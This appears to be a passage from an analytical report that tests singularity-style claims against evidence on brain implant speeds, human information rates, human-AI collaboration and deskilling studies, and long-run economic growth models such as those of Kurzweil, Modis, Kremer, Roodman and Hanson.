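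The 256 electrodes take about 7.7 million voltage readings a second. But at his average of 56 words a minute, the text carries less than 5 bits per second, if each letter carries about one bit. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, therefore distinguishes between the signals an interface can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and what a person means to express. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are reading it, considering it or trying not to say it. A better decoder would find more of these words, but the person would still have to choose among them.

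### Speed, errors and durability

The man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. Before that, he had communicated at 6 or 7 words a minute, through an expert interpreter or with a head-controlled mouse. His 56 words a minute with the implant is eight or nine times as fast, but still about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got more than 99% of the words right. In everyday use, 53% of his sentences were completely correct at first, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct. Part of the gap comes from counting whole sentences instead of words. His sentences averaged 11 words, and a decoder that got 94% of words right would get only about half of 11-word sentences completely right.

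Speech decoding has recently improved more in accuracy than in speed. In 2023, a different participant reached 62 words a minute, with errors in 23.8% of them, according to *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. The two systems had vocabularies of about the same size. A slightly older approach decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute.

More than 90% of the electrodes on each grid could still detect spikes after 19 months, and the pattern of activity during speech had changed little. But the system relied on wires through the skin, a cart of computers and about 20 minutes of setup by carers each day. Card and colleagues studied one person, so they could not tell how well the system would work for others.

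Cursor tests usually ask people to select one square in a grid. With 196 squares, a correct selection conveys about 7.6 bits, so the man's average of 2.9 bits per second equals one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. On a grid of 36 larger squares, he managed only about 1.7 bits per second. Scores from different companies are therefore hard to compare unless the companies used the same test.

### The leading companies in 2026

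Neuralink reports much faster cursor control. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a compilation of the company's own announcements, several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for able-bodied people using a mouse. One exceeded 10 bits per second in his first week. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost control of his cursor when several of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain weeks after surgery. The company restored his control by changing its software. Neuralink says that its later fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that it has recorded no serious harm from the device. In November 2026, it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, the large study that usually comes before an application to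 sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by then.

Surgeons implant Synchron's device without open brain surgery, passing a mesh tube through the jugular vein into a blood vessel over the brain's movement area. Ten people received the first version and used it to send messages, browse the internet and shop. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, says the company paused trials of its wireless second version after it performed poorly in the first volunteers. Synchron blamed a cable and said it had found no safety problem.

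Paradromics completed its first long-term implantation in June (Paradromics, 2026). By September, the participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, could answer open questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company's announcement quotes two sentences that the system decoded perfectly but gives no overall speed or error rate. Two sentences are little evidence of how the system performs all day.

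| Implant | Position | Electrodes | People | Reported performance | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues' speech implant | In the brain | 256 | 1 | 56 words a minute | Research trial |
| Neuralink | In the brain | 1,024 | More than 30 | Cursor at 8–10 bits per second; up to 40 words a minute | Cleared to begin a pivotal trial |
| Paradromics | In the brain | 421 | First in June 2026 | Free speech, speed not given | Early trial |
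| Synchron, first version | In a blood vessel | 16 | 10 | Messages, browsing and shopping | Second version paused |

China has gone furthest towards ordinary medical use. In early 2026, its regulator approved a Neuracle Technology system that restores some hand movement after spinal cord injury. Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026) calls this the first commercial approval of its kind in the world.

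Everyone in these trials had lost movement or speech, so none of the trials gave a healthy person greater abilities. The Neuralink participant who passed 10 bits per second slightly exceeded the average for mouse users, which is lower than the best speeds people reach with a mouse. No participant in the speech trials came close to the speed of a healthy speaker.

Brain interfaces that don't require surgery are generally slower than implants. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports less than half a bit per second for a headband and about 5 to 6 for a mouse. A slow interface can still be useful in medicine. In a randomised trial described in Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026), one group of stroke patients wore a headset that detected when they tried to move a weak hand, and a device on the hand then moved it. After 12 weeks,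 55.5% of that group had made a clinically meaningful gain, compared with 9.6% of those who did ordinary exercises. Kandu sells the system, but a medical journal has published the trial.

Decoding movement signals may also require less training for each person than once seemed likely. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink transferred a decoder from one participant to another, changing only 1% of its settings, and that the transferred decoder outperformed the second participant's existing one. This weakens the objection that brains share no common format, at least for moving a cursor, but ideas may differ far more between people than movement signals do.

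### Do people run at ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister calculate their estimate of about 10 bits per second from the number of outcomes a person could have produced in a task and how long the person took to select one. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely outcomes takes 10 yes-or-no decisions, or 10 bits.

A shuffled pack of cards, for example, has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising the order of a pack means taking in about 226 bits. A champion did this in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. The table gives some of the other rates that Zheng and Meister collected.

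| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Expert Rubik's cube players spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, so slow finger movements do not explain the low rate.

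The senses take in far more information than people use in their behaviour. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister use a round figure of 1 billion and divide it by 10 bits per second, the rate of behaviour, to get a ratio of 100 million. The ratio is lower at the optic nerve, because the retina compresses the signal first. The nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, which is 10 million times the rate of behaviour.

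Published figures for behaviour vary too. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of 39 bits per second when counted by sounds and about 13 when counted by words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting what to attend to at 3 to 4 bits per second. "About ten" is best read as anywhere from a few bits to a few dozen, a range that makes little difference in a comparison with a billion.

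A more serious objection is that the measure leaves out the unconscious control of movement. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in fast implants, gives a figure of 465 bits per second for coordinating the joints. Zheng and Meister deliberately exclude such details unless they change the outcome of the task, so hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count if it types the same letter.

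The relevant data rate depends on the implant's purpose. Making a robotic arm copy every small movement of a natural arm might take hundreds of bits per second, while just telling it to pick up a cup would take very few.

Some people feel that their thoughts are much richer than anything they can say in the time available. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion, like the feeling that an entire visual scene is sharp when only its centre is. Jiang leaves open the possibility of a faster inner stream of thought, because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. An implant that let people produce accurate, deliberate text several times faster than speech would be good evidence for such a stream, but no implant has yet matched the speed of speech.

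### A megabyte in nine days

A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits. At 10 bits per second, a person would need 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days without sleep, to take it in or produce it. A link carrying a billion bits per second would transfer the same file in 8 milliseconds.

The nine-day figure applies only to a file with no predictable patterns, such as random digits. A megabyte of plain English contains about a million characters. Computers normally store each one in 8 bits, but a reader can predict much of the text, so it carries only about a million bits of information. That takes about 28 hours at 10 bits per second, and 6 to 10 hours at the reading speeds in the table.

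At the estimated 10 bits per second, a person could choose among about a thousand prepared options in one second and start an enormous calculation. That rate would limit how much of the result they could check, but not how much data a cable can carry or how much work a cloud computer can do. Zheng and Meister studied ordinary brains, so their results can't rule out Kurzweil's extra layers.

### What writing to the brain has achieved

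Experiments on memory have produced both gains and losses. Most involved epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful memories in each patient. They then stimulated the brain with similar patterns while the patient looked at new images. Performance on memory tests improved by about 35%.

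Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, stimulated the brain only when software predicted that the patient was about to fail to remember a word. This increased recall by about 15%. The effect of stimulation depends heavily on its timing and location. Jacobs, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region made memory worse.

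These devices helped the brain store something the patient was already seeing, but did not insert a new fact or anyone else's memory. The patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so the gains do not show that a healthy person would benefit.

*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), by Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, reports a trial in people who had lost their central vision. Surgeons placed a tiny chip under the retina, and special glasses projected camera images onto it. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read substantially more letters on an eye chart. This is a better result than Zheng and Meister's 2024 account implies. They wrote that decades of work on retinal implants had been unsuccessful and that the patients remained legally blind. The restored vision is still crude, because the chip has only 378 pixels, while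 about a million nerve fibres leave a healthy eye.

An implant may need to stimulate the brain as well as record from it. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher, Downey and colleagues, 2021) describes a paralysed man who could already move a robotic arm with signals from his brain. When sensors in the robotic hand also triggered stimulation that he felt as touch, he could feel when he had gripped an object, which cut the typical time he needed to pick it up and move it from about 21 seconds to 10.

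None of this comes close to uploading a skill. Jiang uses piano playing as an example. Copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would help only if it suited that person's hands, muscle control and hearing. Stimulation might speed up practice, but the learner's brain and body would still have to adjust to each other. Facts may be easier to transfer than physical skills, though nobody has shown how to transfer them.

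### Ultrasound and injected particles

Less invasive methods are at a much earlier stage. Ultrasound can read brain activity by detecting changes in blood flow. In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (2023), Griggs, Norman and colleagues used it to let monkeys control a computer task. In *Functional ultrasound imaging of human brain activity through an acoustically transparent cranial window* (2024), Rabut, Norman and colleagues recorded one man's brain activity while he played a video game and a guitar. Because bone distorts the signal, they recorded through a window he had in his skull after an injury. Blood flow also changes much more slowly than neurons fire, which limits how fast such a device could be.

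Ultrasound can also influence neurons, and there is some evidence that it can slightly improve performance in healthy people. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound modulates the activity of primary somatosensory cortex in humans* (2014), Legon, Sato and colleagues aimed ultrasound through the skull at the brain's touch area. Volunteers became better at telling whether one or two points were touching their skin. The effect was small and temporary, and it involved a simple sense rather than thinking.

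Researchers have tested injected particles mainly in animals. Magnetoelectric particles produce a small electric field when exposed to a magnetic field from outside the body. Kozielski, Jahanshahi and colleagues injected them into the brains of mice and changed how the animals moved (*Nonresonant powering of injectable nanoelectrodes enables wireless deep brain stimulation in freely moving mice*, 2021). The particles needed no wires, but the researchers still had to put a needle through the skull to place them.

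A later experiment placed devices in the brain without surgery. In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (2025), Shubham Yadav, Deblina Sarkar and colleagues attached tiny electronic devices to white blood cells and injected them into the bloodstream of mice. The cells carried the devices across the lining of the brain's blood vessels to an inflamed area. Light from outside the head then powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons. Martins and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that their robots might enter the brain in a similar way.

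The mouse experiment makes that step more plausible, but it did not deliver a device to every neuron, read individual thoughts or send data to a computer. It also relied on inflammation to guide the cells, which would be a poor way to reach the whole of a healthy brain.

### People working with AI without implants

Computers can also extend people's abilities through screens and keyboards. A useful experiment compares people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Many studies don't test AI alone, so they cannot show whether the person contributed anything.

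*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to fall short of that standard when making decisions, and did better when creating things such as text or images. They also tended to exceed it when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to fall short when the AI was better.

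The benefit of pairing a person with an AI system depends on the person knowing when the AI is wrong. Suppose the person answers 80% of questions correctly, the AI answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them is right 98% of the time, so a person who always knew which answer to trust would score 98%. If the person instead replaces the AI's answer with their own on a randomly chosen fifth of the questions, the pair scores only 88%.

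Most of those experiments tested AI systems much weaker than today's, but better systems do not automatically solve the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong. Language models working alone from the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the correct suggestion from the conversation.

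Those models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The result still matters for implants because much of the loss occurred in ordinary conversation, and a faster connection would not have helped users know which symptoms were important.

Workplace studies have been more encouraging. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of two-person teams without it, which shows that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes. Because the experiment did not include AI working alone, it does not show how much the remaining person adds.

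Some people also work with AI much better than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) found that people who were good at understanding another's perspective did better with AI but not when they worked alone, so working with AI seems to be partly a separate skill. METR's early-2025 trial with software developers showed that people can also misjudge how much AI helps them.

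### Does relying on AI weaken skills?

A tool can improve people's results while they use it but leave them less capable without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). An ordinary chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than classmates who never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the lower exam scores.

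Adults learning something new can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and were not clearly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who just let it write the code.

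Some evidence suggests that existing skills can decline too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the fall. The school and programming experiments are stronger evidence of causation, but they concern learning rather than the loss of established skills.

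A permanent cloud link could make this problem worse, because its user might rarely practise thinking without it. Someone who lost the connection could then be less capable than before they had it. The results from students who were given hints suggest that the effect would depend on the link's design.

### When a person still adds something

A person's contribution is clearest when they have information the AI system lacks. Only the man with ALS knows what he wants to say, so even a perfect language model would be useless to him without signals from his brain. Users of ordinary AI systems likewise supply goals and facts about their lives or workplaces that the system would otherwise lack.

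Checking the AI's work is a less secure role, because a reviewer who improves the results now can make them worse once the AI gets better. Suppose an AI system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes but wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 20 cases and spoils about 10, so the pair does better than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 990 correct cases and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer fixes 4 and spoils about 10, so the pair does worse than the AI alone.

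This can happen in one part of a job long before it happens in the rest. In Anthropic's tests of research judgement, for example, Claude usually beat researchers who had gone wrong but not those who had chosen well. A team that could tell these situations apart would do better than either Claude or the researcher alone, but it would have to do so during the work, whereas Anthropic sorted the cases afterwards.

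## Long-run growth and the claim that history is accelerating

Another argument for claim 5, that human history will break with its past, draws on earlier changes in the pace of economic growth. The world economy once needed centuries to double in size. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, writes that it doubled between 2000 and 2019. He notes that growth has sped up markedly at least twice, with farming and with industry, and that hardly anyone foresaw either change. Today's growth of a few percent a year may therefore not be permanent.

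### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, makes the broadest version of the argument that history is accelerating. He argues that progress speeds up because each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. Because he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, he applies the same law to both. He adds that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective, which speeds up progress further.

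In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice that pace, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, which adds up to 20,460 years. But there is no measure of "a year of progress" that covers medicine, transport and computing together, so nobody can check whether the rate doubles.

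Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing, where progress is measurable. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 20th-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the growth rate had risen. But this evidence covers only one technology, and Kurzweil's law is supposed to hold for all of them.

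### The chart of milestones

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) charts important events to show acceleration across the whole of history. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points form a nearly straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

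A line like this is easy to produce by accident. The next event on a list must come before the present, so the gap after an event cannot be longer than the time since that event. All the points therefore lie below a diagonal, and they stay close to it if the gaps are a fairly steady fraction of the time since each event. The table gives some examples from a list of 28 milestones that Kurzweil also charted.

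| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Humans and chimpanzees diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Writing and the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Radio, cars and aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

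Over the full list, the share ranges from 35% to 90%, but this variation is hard to see on axes that cover ten powers of ten. Anyone who picks milestones that are each about half as old as the previous one will get the same line.

People might well pick important events that get closer together towards the present even if history were not accelerating. Suppose one important event happens every year, but people remember only nine from 1 to 10 years ago, nine from 10 to 100 years ago, and nine from 100 to 1,000 years ago. The remembered events in these periods are on average 1, 10 and 100 years apart, which looks like rapid acceleration towards the present. Someone who drew up such a list in 1500 would have seen acceleration towards 1500.

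Kurzweil replied that the line does not depend on his own choices, because 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, show the same pattern. Using many lists removes one person's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share. Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had collected the lists, wrote in a later chapter that only 12 were independent (Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). One of the 15 had arrived without dates, which Modis filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also raised the possibility that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern.

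The chart's pattern also depends on how inventions are grouped. The milestone of 100 years ago combines modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes. Counting these separately would make the early 20th century look far more eventful, and combining more recent inventions would make the present look quieter. Acceleration may still be real, but the chart is very weak evidence for it.

### Do growth curves always bend?

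Modis's main objection was that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has the equation

**X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))**

where *M* is the ceiling, *t₀* is the date at which growth reaches half the ceiling and α sets the steepness. Growth is slow at first because little exists to build on, and slow at the end because little room remains. Rabbits in a fenced field and the spread of a rumour both follow this pattern.

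An S-curve and an exponential are hard to tell apart early on. When the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, but when the S-curve reaches half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. Modis argued that a trend begins to affect society seriously at around 7–13% of its ceiling, so it can grow only 7- to 14-fold from there. He found this pattern in American oil production and world population, and expected it in the number of transistors on a chip.

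Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one approach reaches its limits, another takes over and starts a new curve. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the price of computing kept falling throughout. Modis answered that a series of small S-curves normally sits inside a larger one, which also levels off, and that the small curves become shorter as the large one approaches its ceiling. If new products appear three times as often as they once did, he calculates, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil therefore takes shorter intervals between new technologies as a sign of acceleration, while Modis takes them as a sign that growth is nearly over.

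Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the 28 milestones. The exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change about a year later, which did not happen. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. If today's AI systems count as a milestone, the S-curve forecast was too slow.

Modis's forecast for chips was less accurate. In 2012, he expected the number of transistors to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Thorstad cited 33-million-fold growth from 1972 to 2022, which is about 25 doublings, so the number of transistors on the best chips was still doubling about every two years a decade after Modis wrote.

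Modis is right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever, and Kurzweil agrees. They disagree about how high the ceiling is, and the early part of a curve contains almost no information about that. An S-curve fits past data at least as well as an exponential, because it has an extra adjustable number and approaches an exponential as the ceiling rises. A better fit for the S-curve is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is near.

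### Doubling times of the world economy

Economic output is a better test of whether history is accelerating than a list of events, because economists can add it up without deciding which inventions were important. *Gross world product* is the value of everything the world produces in a year. The online post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long gross world product took to double, using estimates assembled by the economist Brad De Long.

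| Doubling ended in | Approximate years taken |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doubling time fell from a thousand years to 15, so growth was faster than exponential for most of the past two millennia. Since 1975, the doubling time has lengthened. Any theory of long-run growth has to explain both the acceleration and the slowdown.

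### Kremer's model of people and ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the first part. His model rests on two assumptions.

1. More people have more ideas. A new way of growing wheat benefits a thousand farmers as easily as ten, so technology improves faster in a larger population.
2. Better technology supports more people. For most of history, extra food led to more surviving children instead of higher incomes, so the population grew until the average person was no better off than before.

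Together these form a loop, in which a larger population produces ideas faster and the ideas allow the population to grow faster. As an equation,

**growth rate of population = s · P^B**

where *P* is the population, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, each doubling of the population doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long, as in Solomonoff's example of computers that design faster computers. Any value of *B* above zero gives a finite date at which the curve becomes infinite.

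Kremer estimated *B* from population figures running from a million years ago to 1960. Roodman reports the result as 1.22, which means that each doubling took about 43% as long as the one before. Thorstad's warning used a similar curve, fitted by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in 1960, in which population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Real populations could never have followed such a curve to the end. Children take years to grow up, so a human population cannot double in a month, however many ideas people have. Ord identified the same obstacle for AI, where a minimum generation time rules out an asymptote.

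### Roodman's fit

Roodman applied a similar equation to economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added random shocks. In his model, history could have gone differently, for example if an epidemic had delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He could then simulate thousands of alternative histories to see how surprising the real one was.

His preferred estimate of *B* for output is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. The model fits the data well, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions from the previous observation. On the kind of graph he used, even the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle undulations". Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite.

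Tom Davidson, who later worked on the Forethought models, drew a less extreme forecast from Roodman's model in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. The model gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% or less in standard forecasts.

Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. He does not believe that output will become infinite, because that would break the laws of physics. But output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something essential such as natural resources.

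In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is much larger. There are good reasons to think it is at least incomplete. When Roodman began the data a million years ago, early humans had a 97.8% chance of never taking off under the fitted model. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, a curve with *B* at 0.55 and an end date of 2047 also implies that the world economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas growth averaged about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

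The projected date depends on how much weight is given to the recent slowdown. With the million-year data, the median is 2060 using annual figures after 1950 and 2041 using one figure per decade. Roodman prefers the decade figures because short-term ups and downs can distort the annual ones. This is reasonable, but it gives less weight to the recent slowdown, which fits his model worst.

Dates extrapolated from growth curves can be badly wrong. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* presents an earlier fit, a simple curve that matches estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly but implies that output would become infinite on 23 July 2005.

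### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, explained the same history as a series of steps. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divided two million years of output into three periods, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew exponentially within each period, but about a hundred times faster than in the one before.

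In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says that world output has been doubling about every 15 years in the industrial period, roughly 60 times as fast as under farming, which implies a doubling time of about 900 years for farming. He thinks the change to industry is still incomplete and that the doubling time is heading towards six years. If growth then sped up another hundredfold, the economy would double every three weeks.

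Hanson estimated the timing of the next period from how much output grew in each earlier one, which was by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings. At the industrial period's rate of 15 years per doubling, eight doublings take 120 years, so that period should be well advanced if it resembles the earlier ones. He concluded that his data "weakly" suggest a new period within the next century, in which output would double in a matter of days.

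Hanson's estimates have varied. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested a change within about 50 years, to a doubling time of between one month and four years. An essay dated the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a different argument about investment and put the change about 150 years away. In the later post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the economy to be doubling every month or faster within about a century.

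In Roodman's model, growth should keep speeding up as the economy gets bigger, so half a century without acceleration is a problem for it. In Hanson's, steady growth is normal within a period and is little help in predicting when the next one will begin. Hanson's model therefore fits the recent past better, but it is harder to test because decades of ordinary growth would not count against it. It also doesn't explain what would cause the next step, and relies on a pattern with only two earlier examples.

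### Why growth stopped accelerating

The second assumption in Kremer's loop stopped holding as countries became richer and families had fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. The economist Oded Galor argues that new technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to invest more in each child. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in 2015–2020, according to UN figures cited by Roodman. World population was growing by about 1% a year when he wrote, and even the UN's high projection has that rate falling to 0.7% by 2100. Better technology now mainly raises incomes, and the number of people who might have new ideas grows more slowly.

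Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year. Roodman finds no theory of this steadiness as simple as the theory of acceleration, so he can't rule out that steady growth is a temporary pause in acceleration. According to a summary of his work on Open Philanthropy's website, earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment.

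The reply shows that growth could accelerate again, but the present slowdown is not simply bad luck, because falling birth rates have removed one cause of the earlier acceleration. Nothing in the old data indicates that birth rates will rise again.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

The evidence for acceleration before about 1700 is poor because world population figures for that period are rough estimates. One standard database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. If the best estimates were 200 million people in the year 1 and 250 million in 1000, the true number in the year 1 could be anywhere from 50 million to 350 million. Even if the figure for 1000 were exact, the population could have grown fivefold over those thousand years or shrunk by more than a quarter.

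Agreement between sources is weak evidence that their figures are accurate, because historians have often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. Roodman also found what appears to be a large arithmetical error in a published estimate of prehistoric population. The paper gives half a million people, but its stated area and density imply nearly 10 million.

Ancient output is even harder to estimate. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and earlier. For the missing dates before 1500, he assumed incomes rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling in the 14th century, when the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, although historians think the survivors became richer. For the earliest dates, the output series is little more than the population series multiplied by a guess, so it is not separate evidence for acceleration.

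Modern figures miss many improvements in the quality and variety of goods. De Long tried to adjust for this by adding extra fourfold growth between 1800 and 2000. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses his series without the adjustment.

Roodman tested his model by raising and lowering the old figures in line with their uncertainty, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This offers limited reassurance because he moved all the figures in the same direction, and errors in different directions could change the shape of the curve. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built such a model conceded that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than ordinary debate.

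Growth was far faster in the 20th century than in any earlier century, and no plausible error in the figures for ancient times would change that. But the data cannot show whether growth rose smoothly, as in Roodman's model, or in steps, as in Hanson's.

### Could AI repair the loop?

Advocates of an intelligence explosion reply that AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers. Higher output no longer leads to more people, but it could pay for more chips to run AI workers. Companies could then produce workers as they produce machines.

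AI workers would have a large effect on growth even without new ideas. Today, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because each worker ends up with more machines than they can use well. If companies could double workers and machines together, output would roughly double, and the extra output would pay for the next doubling. Output would then grow exponentially, at a rate set by how fast companies could build both. If AI workers also did research, technology would improve faster as their number grew, and growth would accelerate as in Kremer's model.

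Ideas would still become harder to find, as they do in the growth equation for AI research. In Roodman's example, all inputs to production, including workers but not natural resources, expand with output. The economy then remains unstable unless each doubling of technology cuts the new technology that a given research budget yields by a factor of about 500. His calculation from American data since 1930 suggests a factor of about 8, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas would not by itself stop the acceleration.

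The more doubtful assumption is that AI could do nearly all the work. If people still had to do an important part of it, their number would limit growth, just as unautomated tasks could limit AI research. AI workers would also need energy, land, and robots for physical jobs. The historical record can't show whether companies will overcome these limits, but it does show that what matters is whether extra output can buy extra workers of every kind the economy needs.

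### What two breaks can support

Farming and industry each brought a lasting rise in the rate of growth rather than a sudden jump in output, and Hanson thinks the industrial rise is still under way after more than two centuries. Computing followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its basic technology changed several times in the 20th century, and Kurzweil's data show growth becoming gradually faster across those changes. These cases are a precedent for gradual acceleration, but they offer little support for a leap within days or weeks.

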